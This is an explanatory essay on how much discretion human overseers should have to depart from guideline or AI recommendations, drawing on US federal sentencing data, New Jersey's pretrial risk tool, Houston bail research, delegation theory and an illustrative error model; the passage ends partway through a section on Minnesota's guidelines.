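# How much discretion human overseers should have to depart from AI recommendations

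## Sentencing guidelines and AI recommendations: how each works

In an override system, a set of rules or a computer program recommends a decision, a person (the overseer) makes the decision, and sometimes a second person or body (the reviewer) checks it. A decision outside the recommendation is called a departure if the recommendation comes from a guideline, and an override if it comes from an algorithm. Federal courts in the United States have used such a system for sentencing since the 1980s, with trial judges as overseers and appeal courts as reviewers. Hospitals, insurers, welfare agencies and software teams now have their own systems, in which AI makes the recommendations, and each must decide how free the overseer should be to decide otherwise.

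In a hypothetical bail hearing under New Jersey's actual rules, a judge must decide whether to release a twenty-year-old arrested for burglary. A risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), gives him low scores for his risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, and the recommendation is release. The prosecutor wants him held until trial. The judge sees in the file that he spent most of the last four years in a juvenile facility, where he had little chance to miss a court date or get an adult conviction. The scores don't reflect this, so the judge wants to detain him.

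New Jersey law allows judges to depart from the tool's recommendation. A New Jersey Courts leaflet for the public explains that only a judge can decide on release, though a judge can order detention only when the prosecutor asks for it. *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release* (2018), a section of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, requires a judge who orders detention to put findings and reasons in writing. Under a neighbouring section (2021), a judge who sets release terms contrary to the tool's recommendation must also explain why.

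A real appeal, the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey vs. C.W* (2017), ran in the opposite direction. The State appealed after the trial judge refused to detain the defendant. The appellate judges observed that the trial judge seemed to have given weight to low scores, although the scores ignored the defendant's several years in juvenile custody. Pretrial staff had recommended detention, and the trial judge had not specifically explained rejecting that advice. The appeal also raised the new question of how closely a higher court should review such a decision, as the law had been in force only since January of that year.

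### Why Congress wanted guidelines

Before 1987, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence within very wide statutory limits. Marvin Frankel, who became a federal trial judge in 1965, found this alarming. He later recalled that he had to sentence someone within a week or two of becoming a judge, when he knew nothing about penology, and that almost none of his colleagues knew more (Frankel, 1986). A convicted bank robber could get anything from 0 to 25 years, and the sentence depended more on which judge got the case than on the robber or the robbery.

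In *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973), Judge Marvin Frankel called judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable" for a society devoted to the rule of law, a line Time quoted in its report on the book. He complained that rules constrained judges more when they set damages for a bent fender than when they sentenced people. *Navigating the Uncharted Expanse* (Roberts and Freiberg, 2023) lists his remedies as a permanent commission, sentencing guidelines, and meaningful review on appeal. Judges would still consider a defendant's personal characteristics rather than impose one fixed sentence per crime, but guidelines would set the approximate weight of those characteristics so that it no longer varied with the judge's taste.

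Congress adopted the idea in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Before then, a judge announced a term and a parole commission later decided how much of it the prisoner would serve, often about a third. The Act abolished parole and set up the U.S. Sentencing Commission, an agency inside the judicial branch. According to the Commission's *Federal Sentencing* (2025), it has up to seven voting members, including at least three federal judges and no more than four members of one party. The Act also required narrow sentencing ranges, in which the top exceeds the bottom by no more than 25 percent or six months, whichever is greater.

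The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Historical Introduction to the Guidelines Manual* (2025) preserves the first commissioners' own account of how they set the sentencing ranges. Some people urged them to base punishment on desert, others on crime control. The commissioners thought it unnecessary to choose, since either philosophy would lead to much the same sentence in most cases. They started instead with what judges had been doing, using data from 10,000 presentence investigations, and moved away from the data where they saw reason to. For instance, Congress had just raised drug penalties, and past judges had punished economic crime more lightly than apparently equivalent conduct. Federal guideline ranges therefore reflect both the average of past decisions and the commissioners' corrections to them.

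The commissioners also had to decide how finely to divide offenses. A single category for robbery would group an armed raid worth millions with an unarmed theft of a few dollars. With too many categories, courts would classify similar cases differently and bring back the disparity the guidelines were meant to reduce. An early attempt to score every harm in a crime required calculating quadratic roots, and the commissioners dropped it as unworkable.

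### How a judge computes a federal range

The calculation uses an offence level from 1 to 43, which measures the seriousness of the crime, and a criminal history category from I to VI, which measures the defendant's record. Each crime has a base offence level. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *An Overview of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* gives the examples of trespass, at 4, and kidnapping, at 32. The judge then adds or subtracts levels for particular facts.

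Suppose a man robs a bank, shows a gun, takes too little money to raise his offense level, and pleads guilty promptly. The prosecutor brings no separate firearms charge, which could carry a mandatory minimum. Showing the gun adds five levels, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's robbery primer (2026).

| Fact | Levels |
|---|---|
| Robbery (base level) | 20 |
| The money belonged to a bank | +2 |
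| The robber brandished a gun | +5 |
| He accepted responsibility | −3 |
| **Offence level** | **24** |

The robber has one recent prior conviction, with a prison sentence longer than 13 months. That earns him three criminal history points, which puts him in category II (two or three points). The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) gives a range of 57 to 71 months for level 24 and category II. This recommended range spans 14 months, compared with the 25-year spread that Frankel's bank robber faced. It is about as wide as the Act permits, since a quarter of 57 is a little over 14.

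Small findings change the range considerably. Without the gun, the offence level is 19 and the range falls to 33 to 41 months. With the gun and the worst criminal record (category VI), the range rises to 100 to 125 months. The judge decides such facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely than not to be true, even where no jury has considered them.

A probation officer does the first calculation in a presentence report, which the two sides receive at least 35 days before sentencing. They can object to it, and the judge must rule on any dispute that affects the sentence. The judge then weighs the general purposes of sentencing and picks a sentence that is "sufficient, but not greater than necessary". This second step matters because the range deliberately leaves out some factors. Congress told the Commission that education, job skills, employment record, and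 family and community ties were generally inappropriate grounds for recommending prison or its length. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Introduction, Authority, and General Application Principles* (2025), this restriction applies only to the Commission, so the sentencing judge may consider all of these factors.

The force of the range has changed over time:

- 1984: Congress passes the Sentencing Reform Act.
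- 1987: The first manual takes effect, and its ranges bind judges except on limited grounds for departure.
- 2005: The Supreme Court, in *United States v. Booker*, makes the ranges advisory.
- November 2025: The Commission deletes most of the manual's listed departures.

### What an AI recommendation is

In criminal courts, recommendations usually take the form of a score with a cut-off. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) produces two scores from nine factors, including age, the current charge, earlier convictions and missed court dates. According to a measure before the New Jersey Legislature, police officers consult the PSA when choosing between seeking a warrant and issuing a summons, and courts consult it when setting release conditions.

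"AI" is a loose term for these tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research in *Man and Machine* and find that most of the tools in use rely on older statistical methods. The PSA's weights appear to come from an ordinary logistic regression, rounded to whole numbers so that a clerk can add them up. The only working example of advanced machine learning they could identify in crime prediction was a system at Pennsylvania's parole board.

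Their notation helps show what an overseer might add. The tool's prediction is f(X), where X is the recorded facts, and the judge's is g(X, U, ε). U is relevant information that the judge can see and the tool does not use, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. ε is noise, such as fatigue, a defendant's demeanour, or anything else that sways the judge but does little to predict the risk. The functions f and g also differ, because a judge and a formula can weigh the same record differently. In the invented hearing, the years in juvenile custody belong to U, while a bad impression from the way the young man slouched would belong to ε. The judge may find it hard to tell the two apart.

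To turn a probability of rearrest into a recommendation, someone has to decide how high a risk counts as high. A defendant with a 35 percent chance of rearrest is high-risk if the cut-off is 30 percent but not if it is 40. A lower cut-off flags more people who would not reoffend, and a higher one misses more people who would. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of cut-off normative, which seems right because data cannot determine how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime.

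Other systems propose an action. New Jersey, for example, uses a decision-making framework to convert its scores into a recommendation on release. Outside the courts, a system may propose paying a claim or running a command on a server, and the overseer may never see a probability.

A language model can also draft an entire decision, including the reasons, such as a judgment, a scan report or a letter refusing a claim. Departure is harder to define for a draft than for a simple recommendation, because a judge may keep the draft's conclusion but rewrite half its reasoning, which is neither full acceptance nor a clear override. When a judge detains someone despite a recommendation of release, the override is clear and easy to count.

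People in many fields now make decisions with the help of AI output. In child-welfare screening, a hotline worker can see a risk score beside a report of neglect and decides whether to send an investigator. Radiology software marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and the radiologist decides whether it is a tumour. Insurance staff receive an estimate of how much care a patient needs and approve or refuse the bill. Coding agents, which write and run software with some independence, propose changes that a developer accepts or rejects. These jobs differ in pace and in what the overseer knows. The radiologist sees the same image as the software and has years of training in reading such images. A developer approving an agent's hundredth change of the day may know less about it than is recorded in the agent's log.

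### The two systems part by part

| Part | Federal guidelines | New Jersey's pretrial tool | AI in hospitals, insurers and software teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the recommendation | The Commission writes the rules; a probation officer first applies them | The PSA produces scores; a framework turns them into a recommendation | A model that a vendor or an in-house team has built |
| Who may depart | The sentencing judge | The judge, with an explanation | The professional using it, within limits the employer sets |
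| Who reviews | Appeal courts, if a party appeals | Appeal courts, if a party appeals | Usually a manager or auditor, if anyone |
| Who revises the rule | The Commission, subject to Congress | The tool's developers, and the state officials who decide how to use it | The vendor or the in-house team |

The Sentencing Commission also monitors how judges apply the guidelines, though the table's review row omits it. Judges must send the Commission the judgment, the presentence report and a statement of reasons within 30 days. The Commission cannot reverse a sentence, but it receives documents from virtually every case, covering about 62,000 people in 2024, whereas an appeal court sees only the cases that the parties appeal. From the start, the commissioners planned to study when and why judges departed from the guidelines, and to revise the guidelines accordingly. An AI vendor could use overrides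 to revise its system in the same way, provided its customers recorded them with reasons and shared those records.

A guideline is public, while an AI output can be opaque. The bank robber's lawyer can point to the five levels added for the gun and argue that there was no gun. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, could not do that with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose maker keeps its workings private. The state's Supreme Court still upheld his sentence in 2016, reasoning that he could check the facts fed into the tool and that a judge had made the final decision. It forbade judges to rely on the score alone when deciding whether to imprison someone. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, replies to critics of COMPAS that a sentencing judge is nearly as opaque, since federal judges need not explain their reasoning in depth. That is a fair defence of the tool against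 an unaided judge, but a weaker one against a guideline, because a defendant can dispute every step of a guideline's arithmetic. Some tools are also more transparent than COMPAS; the PSA, for example, uses nine factors that fit on a card.

A guideline is partly a moral judgment, while an AI output is often a prediction. A risk score estimates whether someone will miss court or commit a crime, and events can prove it wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a review of six pretrial tools in which the area under the curve, which measures how well a score separates people who go on to fail from those who do not, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Chance would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. A guideline range such as 57 to 71 months cannot be tested this way, because no later event can show that a robber deserved 60 months and not 40. Prediction tools also involve some moral choices, in their cut-offs and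 categories. For example, the New Jersey measure's sponsors object that the PSA does not count some conduct as violent that they think it should.

Guidelines are also more stable than AI systems, which can change with any update. The Commission has made more than 800 amendments since 1987, but it follows a calendar. It publishes a list of priorities, takes public comment, holds a hearing, and votes, usually in April. Congress then has 180 days to object. The changes can be cautious. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) removes 26 of the manual's 298 offence-specific adjustments, and none of those 26 had applied to a single case in five years. The Sentencing Table is still dated November 2016, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Options* (2026) does not change its numbers. A software vendor, by contrast, can replace a model overnight.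 A radiologist who has learned which shadows the old version tended to miss must then start learning again, and may not realise it.

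## What an override adds and what it costs

A recommendation is based on the facts its makers chose to include, so the overseer will sometimes know something important that it leaves out. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. If someone then learns that he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick with the formula.

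Psychologists at the time disagreed about how much statistics on a group could tell them about one person. Gordon Allport thought it a fatal mistake to reason that, if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, this delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. On that view, nearly every case is a "broken leg", an exception that justifies departing from the statistical prediction. Meehl agreed that such exceptions exist, but he warned that people see too many of them.

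If a formula's yes-or-no predictions are right 90 percent of the time, reversing one at random has a 10 percent chance of correcting a mistake and a 90 percent chance of introducing one. Overseers gain accuracy only if more than half of the predictions they reverse were wrong, so they must find cases where the formula fails more than five times as often as usual. The professor's broken leg easily passes this test, because anyone can check it and it settles the matter whatever else is true of him, but his seeming tired at lunch does not. The four years in juvenile custody in the hypothetical bail hearing fall in between, because they cast doubt on the young man's low scores but don't show what he would have done outside.

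Such facts are hard to write into the rule. A reviewer could not verify some of them, such as whether a defendant's remorse is sincere, and others are too unusual for anyone to have described in advance. So a rule-maker who wants these facts to count has to give someone discretion. The trade-off, as Shavell (2007) describes it in *Optimal Discretion in the Application of Rules*, is that adjudicators can act on information that the rules leave out, but their objectives may differ from society's.

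### Noise

Even overseers who share their employer's objectives will disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) is named for this unwanted variability. Its examples include two judges in one courthouse who sentence the same crime differently, and a doctor whose decisions depend on the time of day. Some variability is harmless or even welcome, but Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that if two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong.

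Noise is different from bias, which here means the average error. A judge who sets everyone's bail too high is biased, while one who sets it too high on Mondays and too low on Fridays is noisy, even if the average is right. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book, explains that each adds to the total error independently, so reducing noise is in principle as important as reducing bias.

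Some judges are harsher than others overall, which the book calls level noise. Judges also differ over which cases deserve harshness, which is pattern noise. Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, imagines one judge who is reluctant to grant disability benefits for depression but not for chronic pain, and another with the opposite habit. Occasion noise is variation within one person. For example, a radiologist in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

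Before the federal sentencing guidelines existed, researchers sent federal judges presentence reports, based largely on 20 real cases, and asked what sentences they would impose. In one case, the harshest and mildest answers were more than 17 years apart, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's description of the study.

In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) measured how much different factors contributed to variation in judges' sentences. Interviewers gave federal trial judges across the country the same sixteen invented cases of bank robbery or fraud, each described by seven facts, such as the offender's age, record and role in the crime. Among the 208 judges in the analysis, the facts of the case accounted for 45 percent of the variation in prison terms. Differences in judges' overall severity accounted for another 21 percent. The published figures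 imply that the judges' personal averages had a standard deviation of a little over two and a half years, when the average sentence was seven years. A further 22.8 percent came from judges responding differently to particular facts, and about half of that came from disagreement over how much worse robbery was than fraud. In total, differences between judges accounted for about 44 percent of the variation, nearly as much as the facts of the case.

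These percentages are rough. The invented cases used extremes, such as no arrests against twelve, which probably makes the facts seem more influential than they would be in ordinary cases. Judges with a full file might also have agreed more, though Clancy and colleagues doubt it, citing evidence that sentencing and parole decisions rest on about five factors. They also did not test the same judge twice on one case, so they could not measure occasion noise, and the true disparity is probably larger.

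A fixed formula avoids all three kinds of noise. In Sunstein's account, algorithms give the same answer every time, though they may be biased or make big mistakes. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts most of the theory but argues that anyone applying it must also consider empirical and technical questions. One technical point has become more important since then. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same file can produce different drafts.

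### A model of the trade-off

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses 64 months, the midpoint of the bank robber's guideline range of 57 to 71 months, as the recommendation. It also assumes that there is a right sentence, which might be the average that a very large panel of well-informed judges would reach.

The recommendation can miss the right sentence in two ways. It may contain a shared error, B, which is the same in every case of the same kind. If the Commission had set all robbery sentences six months too low, B would be 6. The recommendation also leaves out features of each case that make the right sentence longer for some robbers and shorter for others. The effects of these features average zero and have a variance of U.

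The overseer estimates this gap with two kinds of error. The first is a personal leaning, with variance L between overseers, that makes some see every robber as worse than he is and others as better. The second is noise, with variance E, that changes from case to case. The overseer then moves a fraction w of the way from the recommendation to the sentence that seems right, so w = 0 means always following the recommendation and w = 1 means ignoring it.

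The final error has two sources. The overseer leaves a share (1 − w) of the true gap uncorrected, and lets in a share w of the leaning and the noise. If all these quantities are independent of each other, the average of the squared error is:

mean squared error = (1 − w)²(B² + U) + w²(L + E)

Raising w shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is lowest when w = (B² + U) / (B² + U + L + E). This means the overseer should move by the fraction of the perceived gap that is typically real.

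Let U be 36, L be 16 and E be 25. Their square roots give typical sizes of 6 months for the case-specific part, 4 months for leaning and 5 months for passing noise.

| Fraction moved (w) | Error if B = 0 | Error if B = 6 | Spread between overseers (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 72 | 0 |
| 0.47 | 19.2 (lowest) | 29.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.64 | 21.5 | 26.1 (lowest) | 2.6 |
| 1 | 41 | 41 | 4 |

If overseers and the AI share no error, overseers who ignore the recommendation do worse than those who always follow it, with an error of 41 against 36. Overseers who go about halfway between the recommendation and their own judgment do much better than either. Suppose a judge reads the robber's file and feels that 74 months is right, when the recommendation is 64. The best response is to add 4.7 months, for a sentence of about 69, still inside the guideline range. Meehl's complaint was that people set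 w, the weight on their own judgment, too high.

A shared error of six months changes the ranking. Following the recommendation becomes the worst policy in the table, and the best w rises to 0.64. Losses are large at the ends of the table but fairly similar across the middle, so an organisation that doesn't know the size of B can guess somewhat wrong without losing much.

The last column shows how much overrides reduce consistency. Two overseers will differ on the same case by w times the difference between their leanings, so the spread across all overseers is w times the square root of L. A ban on departures would remove this spread entirely. But if B is 6, it would also make robbers' sentences six months too short on average, and comparing the judges' sentences would not reveal the error because they would all agree.

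The best amount of discretion also depends on the quality of the recommendation and of the overseers:

- If two overseers judge each case separately and average their views, L + E falls by half, the best w with no shared error rises to 0.64 and the error drops from 19.2 to 13.1.
- If a better AI system reads the whole file and leaves only 3 months of case-specific error (U = 9), the best w falls to 0.18.
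- If an update to that system then introduces a shared error of six months, the best w jumps to 0.52, and the overseers may not know that anything has changed.

The model makes some generous assumptions. It has overseers' leanings average out to zero, but real overseers can all lean the same way, for instance by being too harsh on young men, which creates a shared error. The model also lets an overseer depart partly from a recommendation, which is possible for a prison term but not for a choice between detention and release. In a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is to override only when the perceived gap is large. The numbers are invented because L, E and U are hard to separate in practice. The quality of real overrides is even harder to determine, and researchers have to measure it against outcomes.

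### Bail decisions in Houston

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate rule-like from individual judgment in 22,361 bail decisions made by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, from 2020 to early 2025. The county used to set bail for misdemeanours (lesser crimes) from a schedule that began at $500 and rose in steps of $500. Magistrates nearly always followed it, in hearings that typically lasted a minute or two. Since a court settlement in 2019, they have had to make individual decisions in the more serious misdemeanour cases. A magistrate can grant a personal bond, which releases the defendant without payment, or require a secured bond, which the defendant must pay for before release. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of the cases studied.

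The researchers looked for simple rules that would reproduce each magistrate's decisions. Each rule was a decision tree, a sequence of at most five yes-or-no questions about recorded facts such as the defendant's age and earlier warrants. Quite different trees can fit the same decisions almost equally well, so the researchers generated every tree that scored within 1 percent of the best. This gave them between 7 and 1,188 trees per magistrate. They called a decision unexplainable only if all of that magistrate's trees got it wrong.

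By this test, about 18 percent of decisions were unexplainable, with individual magistrates ranging from 2 to 33 percent. The researchers then read the paperwork for 100 of these unexplainable decisions and found an explanation for every one. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with two incompatible kinds of bond ticked. Others depended on events outside the county. For example, one defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. The rest depended on details that the database did not record, such as how violent a family assault had been.

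The last two groups look like Meehl's broken-leg cases, or at least the magistrates treated them that way. The clerical errors are bad data, and Manchanda and colleagues do not say how many of the 100 were clerical errors. The explanations came from the magistrates' own notes, and a magistrate who acted on a passing mood could still write a respectable reason. The sample is good evidence that magistrates use case-specific information, but weaker evidence that they use it well.

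After removing the unexplainable decisions, the researchers fitted a single tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree reproduced at least 85 percent of those decisions. This figure overstates how closely the magistrates followed simple rules, because it excludes the decisions that simple trees could not explain. On the full set of cases, the best tree for each magistrate reproduced between about 60 and 99 percent of decisions.

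The magistrates' rules also differed from each other, which Kahneman and colleagues call pattern noise. Age was among the most important facts for all 21 magistrates, the number of earlier warrants for 19, and whether the defendant was Black for 12. For defendants aged 24 or under, the trees for one pair of magistrates gave opposite answers in 94 percent of cases.

The researchers matched each case with two similar ones, one heard by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate, to see how much the choice of magistrate mattered. Similar cases had the same result 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate heard both, but only about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates did, a rate that Manchanda and colleagues describe as close to random guessing.

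Both figures should be compared with 71 percent rather than the 50 percent of a coin toss, because two decisions would match that often if every magistrate refused personal bonds at the overall rate of 82.5 percent without reading the file. By that standard, 76 percent is only modest self-consistency, and 55 percent probably means that some magistrates refuse far more often than others. Some of that difference may reflect their cases. A program could name the right magistrate from the case facts alone 12.7 percent of the time, against 4.8 percent by chance, so the magistrates were not seeing quite the same mix of defendants. The cases were also matched only on their recorded facts, and imperfect matching lowers both figures. The 21-point gap between them is therefore better evidence of disparity between magistrates than either figure alone, though the different caseloads may widen it.

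### Free choice within limits

An organisation can rarely set w directly, because it doesn't see what the overseer sees, but it can decide which options the overseer may choose. Economists study this as the delegation problem, in which a principal, such as a legislature or a hospital, hands a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) assumes that the principal cannot align the agent's aims with its own by paying for results. The principal can only commit to a set of permitted decisions and let the agent choose the one it prefers.

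Bengt Holmström analysed the problem in 1977 and proved that, under simple assumptions, the best set of choices to permit is an interval (recounted in Ball and Gao, 2023, *Benefiting from Bias*). The agent may choose anything up to a limit.

Suppose the right sentences for one kind of robbery are spread evenly between 50 and 90 months. The judge knows the right sentence in each case and the legislature doesn't, but the judge always wants five months more than the legislature does. If the legislature allows no discretion, its best single sentence is 70 months, with a mean squared error of 133. Full discretion makes every sentence five months too long, for an error of 25. A cap of 85 months reduces the error to about 21. The judge then adds five months whenever the right sentence is below 80. When it is between 80 and 90, the judge gives 85, which is the average right sentence for those cases.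 In general, the best cap is the decision that the principal (here, the legislature) would make knowing only that the case is serious enough to reach the cap.

The more extra months a judge wants to add, the lower the cap should be. The best cap is 80 months for a judge who wants ten extra months and 70 for one who wants twenty, which leaves that judge no discretion. A floor would be pointless for a judge who is always too harsh. But a legislature writing one rule for hundreds of judges, some too harsh and some too lenient, has reason to set both a floor and a cap, as a guideline range does.

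Letting even a biased judge choose freely inside the interval can keep errors smaller. If the legislature banned sentences between 60 and 70 months, a judge who wanted 63 would give 60 and a judge who wanted 67 would give 70. In this example the average sentence would stay the same, but the errors would grow.

The result holds more widely than in Holmström's original case. Alonso and Matouschek show that the conditions for an interval are met when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) also considers a principal who can only partly commit to leaving the agent's decisions alone, like a manager who may go back on a promise of discretion. If the bias is small, it is still best to let the agent choose freely below a threshold.

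Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, notes that economists have used the interval result to explain spending caps for managers, price ceilings and maximum tariffs. These are single numbers, as the standard theory assumes, and so is a prison term. A letter or judgment drafted by a language model can go wrong in many ways at once, and it is much less clear what an interval around it would be.

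A fixed interval also prevents the overseer from choosing the right answer in the rare case where it lies far outside the interval. Guideline systems handle this by letting judges leave the range if they state reasons that a reviewer can check. An employer could instead set an override budget, which limits how many overrides each person makes but not how large they are.

In Ball and Gao's model, the agent has to work to learn the facts, which the simplest delegation models assume it already knows. Discretion then has a second benefit, because an agent with little control over the decision has little reason to investigate. In some cases, the best set of permitted choices has a gap in the middle, around the choice the agent would make without investigating. Removing that choice gives the agent more reason to look into the case, because its remaining options are worse if it stays uninformed.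 The case-specific information in the error model therefore depends partly on the rules. For example, an overseer who expects a manager to reverse every override may stop reading the files.

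## How often judges depart from guidelines

A departure rate is the share of sentences that fall outside the recommendation. It is only a crude measure of w, the weight that judges put on their own view in the model above. With a range of 57 to 71 months, a judge who moves the bank robber's sentence from 64 months to 70 still counts as following the guideline, while one who gives 56 counts as departing. The rate also doesn't reflect what happens before the judge settles on a range. If the two sides leave the gun out of the case and the judge accepts their account, the range drops to 33 to 41 months, and a sentence of 40 counts as compliance.

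When judges sentence within the guideline range, they choose the bottom more often than the top. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), 31 percent of within-range sentences were at the exact bottom of the range and 13 percent at the exact top, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's tables, *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. Among within-range sentences for drug trafficking, 57 percent were at the bottom. Many drug crimes carry mandatory minimums, so some of those judges might have gone lower if the law had let them.

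Judges sometimes follow a guideline because they have hardly any choice. Aggravated identity theft carries a fixed two-year term, and the guideline sentence is that same term. Of 46 people sentenced for that crime alone, 43 received the guideline sentence. The other three got reductions for helping prosecutors, which is one of the few grounds for going below a mandatory term.

### Who asked for the departure

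The Commission could compare 66,036 federal sentences with their guideline ranges in 2025.

| Sentence | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range | 33,979 | 51.5% |
| Below it, with the prosecution's backing | 16,636 | 25.2% |
| Below it, without that backing | 12,282 | 18.6% |
| Above it | 3,139 | 4.8% |

Almost half of sentences fall outside the range, but judges reject the guidelines less often than that. In more than half of those cases, the prosecution proposed the lower sentence or agreed to it. Judges gave 5,423 defendants a lower sentence for "substantial assistance", which usually means giving evidence against someone else. Another 4,012 received one through early disposition programs, in which prosecutors offer a lower sentence for a quick guilty plea. The manual provides for both, so the Commission counts 68.8 percent of sentences as "under the Guidelines Manual".

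Even the 18.6 percent overstates the conflict. Prosecutors formally objected to the defence's request in 5,771 of those cases, or 8.7 percent of all sentences. They did not object in about 2,800 others, and in most of the rest the judge acted without a request from either side or the paperwork doesn't show whether there was one.

Sentences above the range are rarer but seem closer to a judge acting alone to override a recommendation. In 62 percent of upward variances, the court's form listed something other than a plea deal or a party's motion as the source of the sentence. Many of these increases are small. More than half were in immigration cases, where the median increase was five months.

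The largest sentence reductions tend to be those prosecutors request. The median reduction for substantial assistance was 37 months, about half the sentence, compared with 17 months, or a third, for downward variances. However, a prosecutor's support for a reduction does not prove that the guideline was right. The prosecutor and judge may both think the range is too harsh, and their agreement then hides a fault in the rule.

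### Differences between courts and crimes

Judges in the Northern District of California sentenced within the guideline range in 11.8 percent of cases in 2025, compared with 76.4 percent in the Western District of Texas. Part of that gap comes from the kinds of cases each court hears. Nationally, 69.8 percent of immigration sentences were within the range, compared with 37.8 percent of child pornography sentences. The Western District of Texas lies on the Mexican border and hears many immigration cases.

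Georgia's federal districts are more comparable, because they share an appeals court and none is on a land border. In the Southern District, 75.0 percent of sentences were within the guideline range and 11 percent were variances. In the Northern District, which includes Atlanta, the figures were 35.1 percent and 56 percent. The two courts may hear different kinds of crime, but a gap that wide probably also reflects local habits.

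A court can also have a low within-range rate even if its judges seldom depart on grounds outside the manual. In the Southern District of California, another border court, only 27.4 percent of sentences were within range, a far lower share than in Western Texas. But nearly half of its sentences came through early disposition programs, which Western Texas hardly uses. Variances, which are departures on grounds outside the manual, made up 10.3 percent of sentences in Southern California, the lowest share in the country, and 21.0 percent in Western Texas.

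### The rise since 2022

Nationally, the share of sentences within the guideline range rose from 48.6 percent in 2016 to 51.4 percent in 2019. It then fell to 42.8 percent in 2021 and 41.9 percent in 2022, before rising to 45.7 percent in 2024 and 51.5 percent in 2025. The rise over the last three years could be read as judges returning to the guidelines.

Immigration cases became much more common over those years, and judges usually sentence within the range in those cases. The 2022 figures come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range by Type of Crime*.

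| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration's share of all cases | 27.5% | 37.7% |
| Within-range rate, immigration | 53.0% | 69.8% |
| Within-range rate, all other crimes | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| **Within-range rate, overall** | **41.9%** | **51.5%** |

If s is immigration's share, a its within-range rate and b the rate for everything else, the overall rate is:

overall rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Changing the immigration share s while holding the rates a and b fixed gives the effect of case mix. The larger share adds 1.6 points at the 2022 rates and 3.0 points at the 2025 rates, because the gap between the rates for immigration and other crimes had widened by then. The total rise was 9.5 points, so case mix explains between a sixth and a third of it. The same method attributes 4.6 to 6.3 points to the higher rate within immigration cases and less than 2 points to all other crimes combined.

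In immigration cases, judges' variance rate rose slightly, from 12.6 to 14.2 percent, while early disposition departures fell from 28.0 to 13.1 percent of sentences. Either prosecutors offered fewer of these deals, or more of the cases came from districts like Western Texas that rarely use them. The national tables don't show which.

Outside immigration, the within-range rate rose by 2.6 points, but variances also rose, from 39.6 to 41.4 percent of sentences. Both could rise because the departures listed in the manual became less common. Part of the within-range gain comes from the catch-all category "other", which more than doubled to 1,551 cases, 98 percent of them within range. Many of these seem to be immigration cases classified under a different label. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report*, with preliminary figures for 2025, listed 1,271 "national defense" cases,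 mostly against non-citizens and with a median sentence of zero months. The final tables list only 273, while "other" is nearly twice its preliminary size. Without immigration and "other", the within-range rate rose from 36.9 to 38.1 percent in three years, so on these figures judges defer to the guidelines about as much as they did in 2022.

Comparisons with later years will be harder. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* explains that the Commission cut sentencing from three steps to two in November 2025. With most of the manual's departures gone, judges will probably record many of the same decisions as variances. The variance rate could then jump even if the sentences stay the same.

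### Minnesota, Virginia and England

Other guideline systems bind judges more or less tightly than the federal one, and one might expect tighter rules to produce higher compliance.

| System | When a judge may depart | Share of sentences that follow the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | The range is advisory; appeal courts review the sentence | 51.5% (2025) |
| Minnesota | For "substantial and compelling" reasons, open to appeal | 71.5% (2024) |
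| Virginia | Freely, with written reasons; no appeal over the guideline | More than 75% (since 1995) |
| England and Wales | When following the guideline would be contrary to the interests of justice | Well over 90% (2010–2015 survey) |

In 1980, Minnesota became the first state to adopt sentencing guidelines. Each cell of its grid recommends a number of months and either prison or a stayed sentence, which usually means probation, often with some time in a local jail. A judge can go up to 15 percent below or 20 percent above that number without departing from the guidelines. To go further, the judge must state substantial and compelling reasons on the record. Since *State v. Evans* (1981), the state's Supreme Court has usually limited upward departures to twice the recommended term.

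Minnesota's total departure rate was 28.5 percent in 2024, up from 13 percent in 1981, according to the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *2024 Sentencing Practices Report* (2026). Judges imposed prison in only 33 of the 8,786 cases where the guidelines recommended a stayed sentence, but gave a stayed sentence in 2,211 of the 5,407 cases (41 percent) where the guidelines recommended prison. Prosecutors agreed or did not object in 64 percent of those 2,211 cases and objected in 14 percent. The court did not report their position in the rest.

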